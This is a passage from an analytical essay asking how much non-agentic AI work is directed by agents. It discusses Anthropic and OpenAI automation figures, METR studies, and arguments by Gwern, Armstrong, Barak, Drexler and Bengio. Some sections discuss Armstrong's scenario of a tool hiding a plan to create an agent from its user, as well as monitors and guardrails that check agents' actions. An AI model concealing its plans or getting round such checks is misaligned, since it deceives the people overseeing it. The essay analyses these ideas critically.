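These numbers measure the supply of tools, so an unused tool counts as much as one that agents call a million times a day. Cohere cites a smaller analysis by Stein (2026) in which software and information technology accounted for 67% of tools but 90% of downloads, so demand may be even more concentrated than supply. The public directories also omit tools that companies build for their own use. Cohere therefore calls the 2.6% a floor, which seems too strong, because unpublished tools would raise the percentage only if they passed the test more often than published ones. Cohere finds it plausible that unpublished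 tools are weighted towards recorded office work, but it did not observe them. The language model that applied the test could also have passed too many tools.

The test itself is a bigger problem for estimating $c$. It rejected any tool that only informs its user, or that handles one step of a process while a person coordinates the rest. Directed tools mostly do these two things, though excluding them makes sense when looking for automated jobs. AlphaFold would probably fail the test, since predicting a structure is one step in designing a drug. When Cohere sorted the rejected tools into 1,136 categories of work, 693 of these were fragments of familiar tasks, such as single components of keeping a computer system correctly configured. An agent that can combine such fragments may have little need for a tool that does a whole task.

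For the same reason, the lack of tools for 419 occupations is weaker evidence than it seems that agents are absent from them. An agent working for a surveyor can still search the web, run calculations and fill in a spreadsheet with general-purpose tools. The count does suggest that developers have concentrated on a fairly narrow range of jobs. Cohere found that experts' judgements of what AI could feasibly do predicted which occupations got tools, but workers' wishes about what to automate did not.

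### Who "leads" the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an R&D Automation Index for its own research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the method. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to records of its work, including Slack messages.

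In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Agents at AL4 presumably choose most of their own tool calls, but agents at AL3 can choose tool calls too, as the coding agent did even when its engineer read every line. The share of Anthropic's research work in which agents direct tools is therefore about 26% if only AL4 is counted, but may be more than 90% if AL3 and above are counted. Neither figure measures how much tool work goes on inside each task, or how much of it people ask for themselves.

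The ratings may also be inaccurate. Anthropic used its own models to make them, and those models might be too generous or too harsh about work done by other copies of Claude. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method for other companies to produce comparable figures. Written records may also leave out some thinking, and more of the missing thinking is likely to be human than AI.

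In November, outside evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that the researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant and that progress doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these could soon matter more. This is compatible with the index, because a task that Claude "leads" still has a human supervisor, but it suggests that the 26% contains less than a proportionate share of the most important thinking. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the findings.

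### Hours and money at the same company

Anthropic has since released figures in two other units. An internal study from October compared the hours agents and people worked. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that agents' total hours overtook employees' in March 2026, and that by August the agents employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that these are hours of computing and running tools, which need not correspond to any particular amount of useful work.

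The share depends heavily on the conversion rate. If an hour of an agent's running time counted as an hour of human work, those agents would account for about 86% of the combined total. If it counted as six minutes, they would account for about 38%. It could also count as more than an hour, since agents write code much faster than people can type it.

In the same study, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for people to give instructions, decisions or approval. The share of interactive sessions that people devote to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are some evidence that people still make many of the decisions at Anthropic, whose agents are among the busiest anywhere. It is less clear how closely people can check the work. iXBT reports Anthropic's estimate that in some teams, reading everything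 Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

Agents pulled ahead slightly later when measured by money than by hours. Rai reports that in April 2026 the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff. That spending figure excludes stock, which can be a large part of technology workers' pay. The prices are also for Claude's running time, whether or not it produces anything useful. Between January and September, the value of Claude's work rose more than 250-fold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A 250-fold increase in useful thinking is hard to reconcile with that estimate, even though doubling the pace of research may take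 much more than twice the thinking, because experiments also need computing power and time.

### What a direct measure of $c$ would need

None of these studies measures $c$, and Anthropic's Economic Index report (2026) doesn't either. It rates how much autonomy people gave Claude in a sample of conversations from November 2025. Someone who lets Claude decide how to write an essay has given it a lot of autonomy, but Claude may write the essay without calling any tools. A direct measure may exist elsewhere, perhaps in a company's private records.

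The closest published figure may be in a footnote by Johnston and colleagues. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called at least one outside tool. A turn is one user message and everything the system does in reply. Codex therefore often directs tools, and ChatGPT sometimes does too, although it is the "conversational" product. But a turn with one web search counts the same as a turn with 500 program runs, and nobody counted how often people used the same tools without an agent.

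$c$ would be much easier to measure for a single tool than for an economy. The supermarket chain could record whether a buyer, a script or an agent sent each request to its forecasting program. If agents sent 300 of 400 similar requests in a month, $c$ for that program would be 0.75, measured by requests. The chain would have to give its agents their own accounts, since an agent that logs in as a buyer leaves a record that looks like the buyer's.

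Anthropic may already have much of the data needed for this measurement. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that every action they take first passes through an automatic monitor. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month. Comparing its records with employees' own use of the same tools would give a value of $c$ for one company. Anthropic also estimated that safety work received about 12% of the computing power behind its AI-driven research in one week of July, so it must have estimated the total computing power that research used. Dividing that total by all the computing power the company used for research would give a rough measure of how much of its computing agents direct.

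Direction includes both asking for an output and deciding what to do with it, and even a complete log would record only who asked. Someone would have to trace a sample of forecasts through to the supermarket's orders to find out who decided on each order.

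## Whether tools will remain separate from agents

The fraction $c$ of tools' work that agents direct matters only if tools keep doing a lot of the thinking. If developers turn most tools into agents, little tool work will be left for anyone to direct. Some writers expect this because they think the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. Others expect the most capable systems to remain non-agentic, with agents as a thin layer on top.

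### Why acting might improve thinking

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic, since people want things done and advice is only a step towards that. The second is that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments and how long it computes should learn more from the same effort.

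Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a compound breaks down. She knows it is between 0 and 100 degrees, and each test shows only whether the compound survives at one temperature. If she fixes all her test temperatures in advance, she needs about 100 tests to find the answer to within a degree. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she needs only seven. She starts at 50 degrees, goes to 75 if the compound survives or 25 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the range. To narrow the answer to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range, fixed sampling takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tests and adaptive sampling about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, so the advantage of adaptive sampling grows with the precision she wants.

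Gwern cites a result of this form from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program picks the examples it learns from. The result comes from a toy problem, and most real gains are smaller. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a more dramatic case. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game contained. Programs that learn only from human games can also go badly wrong after a terrible move, since good players rarely make such moves and the records contain no reply to them.

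Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. He calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He still expects agents to outcompete tools as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

One problem with this argument is that Gwern counts very small choices as actions. His list includes attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others. AlphaFold uses attention, but it still returns a protein structure and stops. Choosing which parts of the input to weight more heavily doesn't require any objective beyond the request.

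Choosing experiments is closer to what people usually mean by agency, but the part that chooses can be separate from the part that learns. The chemist's halving rule, for example, would fit in a few lines of script. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this separation is possible in much harder science too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) claims that researchers can turn a system's probabilistic predictions into experimental designs without using reinforcement-learning agents. And if an agent selects the training data for the next AlphaFold, the product is still a tool, only a better one. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to expect agents in AI development, but a weaker reason to expect tools to disappear.

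### An agent that declines to act

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to do anything except answer, so every way of behaving that is open to a tool is open to an agent too. Call these ways of behaving policies, let $\Pi_T$ be the set open to a tool and $\Pi_A$ the set open to an agent, and let $V(\pi)$ be how well policy $\pi$ does at some task. Since $\Pi_T \subseteq \Pi_A$,

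$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_T} V(\pi)$$

He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, so that it stops acting there. He also assumes that its horizon is long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. He adds that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent, since the inequality allows this.

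The assumptions matter because the inequality compares the best possible policies, whereas training finds merely good ones, and a larger set of options can make a good policy harder to find. The antibody-designing agents of Alpman and colleagues sometimes did worse with tools than without them. By the logic of the proof, this should never have happened, because the agents could have ignored the tools.

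The proof also does not account for cost. People will use a tool that is slightly worse than an agent if it is much cheaper or more predictable. An agent can also match AlphaFold by calling it, as the Virtual Lab's agents did, in which case the inequality holds and the tool stays in use.

### Plans that call for an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI risk, gives a different reason in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with her resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing she owns. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

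The supermarket's manager might ask a planning program how to waste less fruit. In one plan, she reads a forecast each morning and adjusts the order. In another, the program is connected to the ordering system and can adjust orders every few minutes, all night. The second plan probably wastes less fruit, so a program that ranks plans by waste will put it first, even if the program has no wish to be an agent. Armstrong notes that the plan may not even mention agents. It could be a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the program constantly and do whatever it recommends.

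In the comments on the essay, one reader objects that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would keep going after the task was done. Armstrong answers that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only what the tool does, and the plan it suggests can still be to build an agent. He seems right, but the plan has no effect until somebody adopts it, and the manager can ask for the best plan that leaves her in charge of orders.

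Armstrong goes further and suggests that, depending on its preferences, a tool might hide this part of its plan. This requires the extra assumption that the tool chooses its words based on what the reader will do after reading them. Karnofsky's tool finds the action that scores highest and displays it, without selecting the display for its effect on the reader. A program that did choose its words that way would already be pursuing an objective beyond the request, so it would be an agent before it made any plan.

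Another commenter objects that the scenario is too vague, and that future tools will probably descend from earlier tools that never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong claims only that the argument works in a toy setting, and says it would take a much longer project to find out how far it generalises. A third commenter asks how to stop people making a tool more agentic when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", which may be the more realistic worry. For example, the manager might let the program order bananas this month and strawberries the next, without ever asking it for a grand plan.

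### The forklift and its driver

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that most of the intelligence in AI systems will stay non-agentic, even if agents are everywhere. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) uses the example of a person driving a forklift. Together they can lift more than a champion strongwoman, although the person is weak and the forklift can't decide what to lift. Barak suggests thinking of intelligence the same way, as belonging to a whole system whose parts can contribute to it separately.

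The forklift in Barak's comparison is a pretrained language model. Developers train it on a huge, fixed collection of text to predict what comes next. Text can pose almost any problem, so a good enough predictor can help solve almost any of them, but it has no goal of its own. The driver is whatever points the predictor at a goal, which could be a person, a prompt or some further training. Barak estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computing power behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. He said this was because a model can take trillions of learning steps on existing text, but could not take that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

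Barak describes the relationship between tools and agents as specialisation more than competition. He doesn't predict that people will avoid agents or argue that a person must always be in the loop. He expects that if many agents draw on the same predictors, a world of many agents with competing objectives is more likely than a world with one dominant agent, though he adds that this might not be safer.

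The 99.9% figure is badly out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from scaling up pretraining to giving pretrained models large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL). For example, the software company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that its coding model used more computing power in training after pretraining than in pretraining itself. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of computing power went to "additional training and RL". These are one company's figures for models that specialise in code, and the 85% combines reinforcement learning with other training, which may include more text prediction. Other developers have published little data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and suggests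 that the method has probably become much more efficient.

So the driver is no longer always a thin layer that a developer could remove. In a model like Composer 1.5, the same network holds what it learned by predicting text and what it learned by pursuing rewards. This weakens Barak's account of where the intelligence comes from. It has less effect on how people can use such a model, since they can still ask it one question, read the answer and stop there.

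A more basic reply to Barak is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent. A commenter on his essay points to AutoGPT, a program from 2023 that did this with OpenAI's models. The method is a simple loop:

1. A program puts a goal, and a record of everything that has happened so far, into the model's prompt.
2. The model returns the next action.
3. The program carries out the action, for example by running a search or a piece of code.
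4. The program adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step, until the model returns a message that the task is finished.

The model may have no memory between steps, but the record serves as one. The prompt gives the model a goal, and the program lets it act. Early versions of the loop often got stuck or strayed from the task, but today's coding agents use much the same design and can finish long tasks.

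Barak accepts that people can build agents this way, and his reply to Gwern grants that agents are useful and that developers will make them. The loop is therefore a strong objection to the hope that we can avoid agents by building only predictors. It is much weaker evidence that predictors will disappear, because running a model in a loop doesn't change the model, and other people can still ask it single questions.

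### Many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, proposes a design in which tools never need to merge into one general agent. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which takes a request, works within limits on time and resources, delivers a result and stops. One might translate contracts while another designs circuit boards. Some services develop new services, so the collection can grow to cover tasks nobody anticipated. AI research can then speed up as its steps are automated, without any single system improving itself in pursuit of a goal.

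A city that wanted a bridge could ask one service for designs, a second to look for weaknesses and a third to estimate costs. Engineers and councillors would compare the options and choose. Drexler's later essay *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapts this to large language models. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among the plans that hold up, and agents with set budgets and deadlines carry out the parts. This version includes agents, but none of them is in charge of the whole project.

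*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Drexler's 2019 report as claiming that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The essay also quotes an objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that an economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special-purpose software for all of them, and that by the time the software was ready, some tasks would have changed and new ones would have appeared. Drexler answers that services which build other services could keep up with the changes if they were fast and cheap enough.

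So far, developers have mostly built general language models, and customers use the same model to translate a contract, write code and plan a holiday. This counts against the idea that capability will stay in narrow programs. But a general model can still do a bounded task, such as translating one contract and then stopping, and Drexler's later design works with general models in every role.

A harder problem is that something has to decide which service to call next. In Drexler's design, people keep the important choices, but the services would work equally well if an agent made those choices. A city could connect the bridge services to an agent and ask it for a finished bridge. Each service would still be a tool, but the agent would direct them all. If Drexler is right about how AI will develop, there will be a very large amount of non-agentic thinking, and his design leaves open whether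 people or agents will use it.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose building a very capable system and deliberately keeping it a tool. In their account, three things make a system agentic: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to affect the world. They think a system needs all three to cause a loss of human control. Their proposed Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and it can affect the world only by reporting probabilities.

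The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data in terms of causes and effects. An inference machine then takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$ and estimates the probability of $Y$ given $X$, averaging over the theories and giving more weight to the more plausible ones. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes long plans hard to carry out.

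Scientist AI would also treat text differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Suppose a mayor writes that a bridge is safe. Scientist AI would record as fact only that the mayor wrote this. It would treat the bridge's safety as unknown, and as one possible cause of the statement, alongside others such as an approaching election. A user could then ask about the bridge and get an estimate of its safety, whereas a language model might just imitate what a mayor would say.

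*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a more formal argument. Its predictor should come as close as possible to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. The training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may score the predictor on how well it explains the data, but never on what happens after people act on its answers. They may not even choose between two versions based on which made better forecasts once in use, because a predictor rewarded for those forecasts could do better by making the world easier to forecast.

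Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as dangerous if using it would bring too high a risk of some serious harm, even with a safety check on its answers. They prove, under certain conditions, that

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous } Q) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score in training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured some predictors over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors 100 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

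Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because a serious harm would need many wrong answers that fit together, and few predictors would make just those errors. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is modest because nothing in consequence-invariant training favours those predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but how reassuring the bound is depends on how accurate the two estimates are.

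Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but has no finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026), the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, announced in July 2026 that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero plans to use them to train and evaluate core components at scale. There is no public evidence yet that such a system can compete with ordinary language models.

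Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their papers that the loop would also work on Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. They also concede that requests for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, a concern close to Armstrong's. The 2026 argument covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents that people build on it to later work.

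One of the main intended uses of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Bengio and colleagues think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a world that relied on such guardrails would involve a great deal of work by non-agentic AI. Agents and people would both direct that work, because the agent's proposal determines what the predictor has to assess, while people set the level of risk at which the system blocks an action. They keep effective control over the check as long as the agent can't skip it or change the level.

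### One model in two roles

Running a tool in a loop can make it part of an agent within a minute, so it makes more sense to classify uses of a system than the system itself.

| Use | Role | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| A biologist gives AlphaFold a sequence | Tool | The biologist |
| A lawyer asks a language model one question | Tool | The lawyer |
| The same model runs in a loop to fix a program | Part of an agent | The agent directs its own steps, towards the user's goal |
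| That agent asks another copy of the model to summarise a page | Tool | The agent |
| A predictor checks an agent's next action | Tool | The agent and the people who set the limit |

Some uses are still hard to classify as tools or agents. A chat assistant that runs two searches before it answers only just counts as choosing steps towards an objective. The classification can also depend on the period considered. Google Maps returns a route and stops, but *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that Google also constantly experiments on its users to increase their use of the product. Over a year, the whole operation looks more like the pursuit of a goal, although people at Google still set that goal.

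The summary in the table's fourth row could also count as part of the agent's own thinking, since the same model does both jobs. Counting it that way doesn't change the agent-directed share. Moving $x$ units of agent-directed tool work into $A$ turns the numerator $A + cT$ into $(A + x) + (cT - x)$, which is equal to it, and the total stays the same. But the move lowers $c$, unless agents direct all the tool work. Two researchers could therefore agree about how much thinking agents direct while disagreeing about whether agents direct most of the tool work.

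### What each outcome would change

General models will probably keep serving as both tools and agents, while specialised programs such as AlphaFold survive as tools because agents need them as much as people do. Non-agentic AI would then still do a lot of thinking, but how much depends on how often people give whole jobs to agents instead of asking tools for help.

The hypothetical economy in which people do 40 units of thinking, agents 10 and tools 50 shows why this matters. At the start, agents direct 10 of the tools' units, so they do or direct 20% of all thinking. Suppose people take 30 units of work they had been doing with tools and give it to agents, which do the thinking themselves. Agents then do 40 units and direct 10 of the 20 that tools still do, so their share is 50%. If tools instead keep all their work and agents take over directing those 30 units, agents do 10 units and direct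 40, so their share is also 50%.

Life in the two economies would be very different. Where agents have replaced tools, only 20 units of thinking remain available to whoever asks. Most of the other work AI does comes from systems with objectives, so the results depend heavily on what those objectives are and whether people can correct them, and less on who directs the remaining tools.

Where separate tools still exist, control of all 50 units of their work could still pass to someone else. The supermarket could give its forecasting program back to the fruit buyer tomorrow, as long as it still employed one who knew how to use it. An agent could also gain control of a tool it did not help build. The program would work equally well for the buyer or an agent, so a great deal would depend on who could send it requests and act on its answers.

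## Why people might hand the direction of tools to agents

The simplest way for an agent to get that access is for people to give it. The argument that they will do so on a large scale goes like this:

1. AI tools become very fast and cheap.
2. People then hold the work up, because they take so long to direct the tools.
3. Agents become able to do the directing.
4. Competition rewards the people and firms that let them.
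5. So most direction passes to agents.

Each owner can decide, for ordinary business reasons, to let agents direct her tools. Together, these decisions could put agents in charge of most of the work done by non-agentic AI, without anyone planning it for society as a whole.

The argument could hold for small decisions about how to use tools but not for large ones. If the supermarket's manager chose every step herself and had a machine carry it out, she would be delegating only execution. When she asks an agent to order next week's fruit, the agent decides which forecasts to run, but she has decided what they are for. If the agent also decides whether the shop should sell fruit at all, she has handed over much more of the direction.

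### Fast tools, but not always cheap ones

Programming offers some of the best evidence that AI tools have become fast. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI product with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The products came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. Autocomplete, the only one that is strictly a tool, raised the number of lines of code by 228%. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines.

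It is less clear that the work has become cheap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that let its developers use AI coding products without a spending limit. Average monthly spending per developer on one of these products, Anthropic's agent Claude Code, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output rose much less, so spending per change to the code went up more than tenfold. Still, the argument depends only on AI being cheap compared with people, and $856 is a small fraction of what a programmer costs in a month.

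### How a person becomes the slow step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why faster tools put pressure on whoever directs them. Suppose an analyst produces a sales report in 100 minutes. For 10 of those minutes, she decides what to ask her tools and what to do with their answers. The tools run for the other 90. If directing becomes $d$ times faster and the tools become $t$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

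$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.1}{d} + \dfrac{0.9}{t}}$$

Making the tools 100 times faster cuts the job to 10.9 minutes, about 9 times faster. However fast the tools get, the speed-up can never exceed 10 times, because she still spends 10 minutes directing them. If an agent also takes over the directing and does it 20 times as fast, the job takes 1.4 minutes, about 71 times faster than at the start.

| Minutes for one report | Analyst directs | Agent directs |
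|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 100 | 90.5 |
| Tools 100 times faster | 10.9 | 1.4 |

The agent is the same in both rows. It saves less than a tenth of the time with the original tools, and the analyst's employer might well prefer her judgement, but it makes the job nearly 8 times faster with the fast tools. So the benefit of replacing her grows as tools get faster, even if agents don't improve. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* likewise argues that once people cause most of the delay, it may be worth replacing them with an AI that is inferior in many other respects.

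Gwern's example in that essay is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the firm more than twice as fast. Firms therefore keep people out of individual trades, which makes it hard for anyone to step in when a program goes wrong. Gwern thinks this helps explain how faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

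People lost their role more gradually in advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the playing, and the human, often not a grandmaster, picked among the moves it suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. The human's job has since been reduced largely to preparing the program's openings before the game.

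Chess and trading are unusually favourable examples for the argument. The rules of chess set a single aim, and a game produces a result within hours. Trading firms can count their profits every day. In most work, people disagree about what they want and may not find out for years whether they got it. Trading programs also often follow rules that people wrote in advance, and to that extent people still direct the trading.

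### Other things that hold work up

Once tools have sped up the computing in a project, another step may still take longer than human direction. Suppose a drug project takes 100 days, with 10 spent on human direction, 40 on computing and 50 on laboratory work that can't be sped up. Tools that run 100 times faster cut the total to 60.4 days. An agent that also directs the work 20 times faster cuts it to 50.9. Handing over direction would save the company less than ten days on an important project, so it might reasonably keep its scientists in charge. Even research done entirely on computers can have a similar bottleneck. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power limits progress in AI research and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

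Amdahl's law also describes how long one job takes, but a person can keep several going at once. An analyst who spends 10 minutes directing each report can finish at most 48 in an eight-hour day. She can reach that number even with the slow tools if she starts new reports while the old ones run. Faster tools would deliver each report sooner, but the time she spends directing each one limits how many she can finish, so she could complete a 49th only by spending less time on the others.

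Most users don't seem to be near that limit with agents yet. Johnston and colleagues found that about two thirds of the business users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, never ran two tasks at once during a week in June 2026. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% stuck to one task at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week. Someone supervising five agents has to leave more of the small decisions to each of them.

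Demirer and colleagues provide better evidence that people slow work down, because they tracked the extra code through the later stages of production. AI raised the number of commits (batches of changes that a developer saves together) by 180%, but developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The researchers attribute this to the fact that people still have to review the code and get it ready for users, and haven't become much faster at either.

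They also estimated how badly a shortage of human effort limits the result. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. They put it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. Amdahl's law is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, so people seem to be an even tighter bottleneck in software than the analyst was. If her 10% weight carried over, the formula for output $Y$, given tool speed $t$ and directing speed $d$, would become

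$$Y = \left(0.9\,t^{-3} + 0.1\,d^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Changing each 3 to a 1 gives Amdahl's law. With the 3s, infinitely fast tools would multiply output by only about 2.2, compared with 10 under Amdahl's law. Replacing the person would also raise output more than it would under Amdahl's law. If the tools were 100 times faster, replacing her with an agent that directed 20 times as fast would raise output almost 20-fold. However, the 10% is invented, and the human effort in the researchers' model includes ordinary work as well as direction.

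Some of the loss may have causes other than slow review. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces for apps and other software, but no increase in how much people used them in the three months after launch. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people needed more time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. If people don't want more apps, an agent that reviews code faster will not help its owner much. The study is good evidence that people have delegated writing code, which is mostly execution, but it doesn't measure who decided what to build. It is relevant to direction mainly because it shows where the next large saving would be.

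### What agents can direct so far

METR measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete on its own. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a large collection, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year.

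These figures have become harder to interpret as agents have improved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that length by spring 2026. The estimates of how long people need are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting these estimates might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

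Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's original tasks were mostly in software and research. In another January note, METR (2026) said that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. By that ratio, an agent with an eight-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about 5 to 12 minutes on such tasks. Many older programs can only be operated through the screen. The supermarket could put an agent in charge of its forecasting program much sooner if the program accepts typed requests than if somebody has to click through its menus.

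Time horizons are evidence that agents can make the many small decisions about tools that a long software task requires. They are weaker evidence that agents can make larger decisions, such as which task to do and what counts as success, because METR makes those. At a 50% success rate, an owner who receives ten reports also has to work out which ones are wrong, and there will be about five.

OpenAI's September account of its own research describes something closer to real work. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was judging its own product by its own measurements. It used an AI classifier to check whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.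 Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

This means that in a substantial minority of these successes, an agent did half a day's work or more without anyone stepping in. An intervention could be a small correction or a change of plan, so we can't tell from the number alone how much direction people kept. Johnston and colleagues found that among Codex users outside the company, the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. They infer that people tend to hand over the broadest part of a job first and then refine the result with narrower requests.

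OpenAI's researchers seem to have kept the large decisions. The company says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When it sorted its agents' text by type of activity, high-level planning made up a minimal share. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few words can set a year's priorities while the resulting code runs to millions of words, but it is consistent with the company's description. OpenAI's evidence therefore suggests that researchers delegate execution and many small choices about tools, but gives little support to the idea that agents already choose the aims.

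OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. If OpenAI succeeds, agents in at least one field will be able to make decisions that its researchers now make themselves.

### Agents against people with equally good tools

Delegating to an agent gives a competitive advantage only if the agent does better than the alternative. Gwern thinks it usually will, because people want results from AI more than advice. Drivers would rather be driven than get excellent directions, and investors would rather have the profit than a tip about a stock that will be a good buy for a few microseconds. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. But he expects the pressure to adopt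 them to continue, and people to prefer them unless they are considerably worse.

The sales report example shows why it matters that Grace compared agents with people who have equally good tools. Suppose the analyst gets a planning tool that suggests what to ask and summarizes the answers, so that directing a report takes her 2 minutes instead of 10. With the fast tools, the whole job then takes her 2.9 minutes, compared with 1.4 for the agent. The agent's speed advantage falls from nearly eightfold to about twofold. Her employer might gladly accept the slower work to keep somebody who knows what the report is for.

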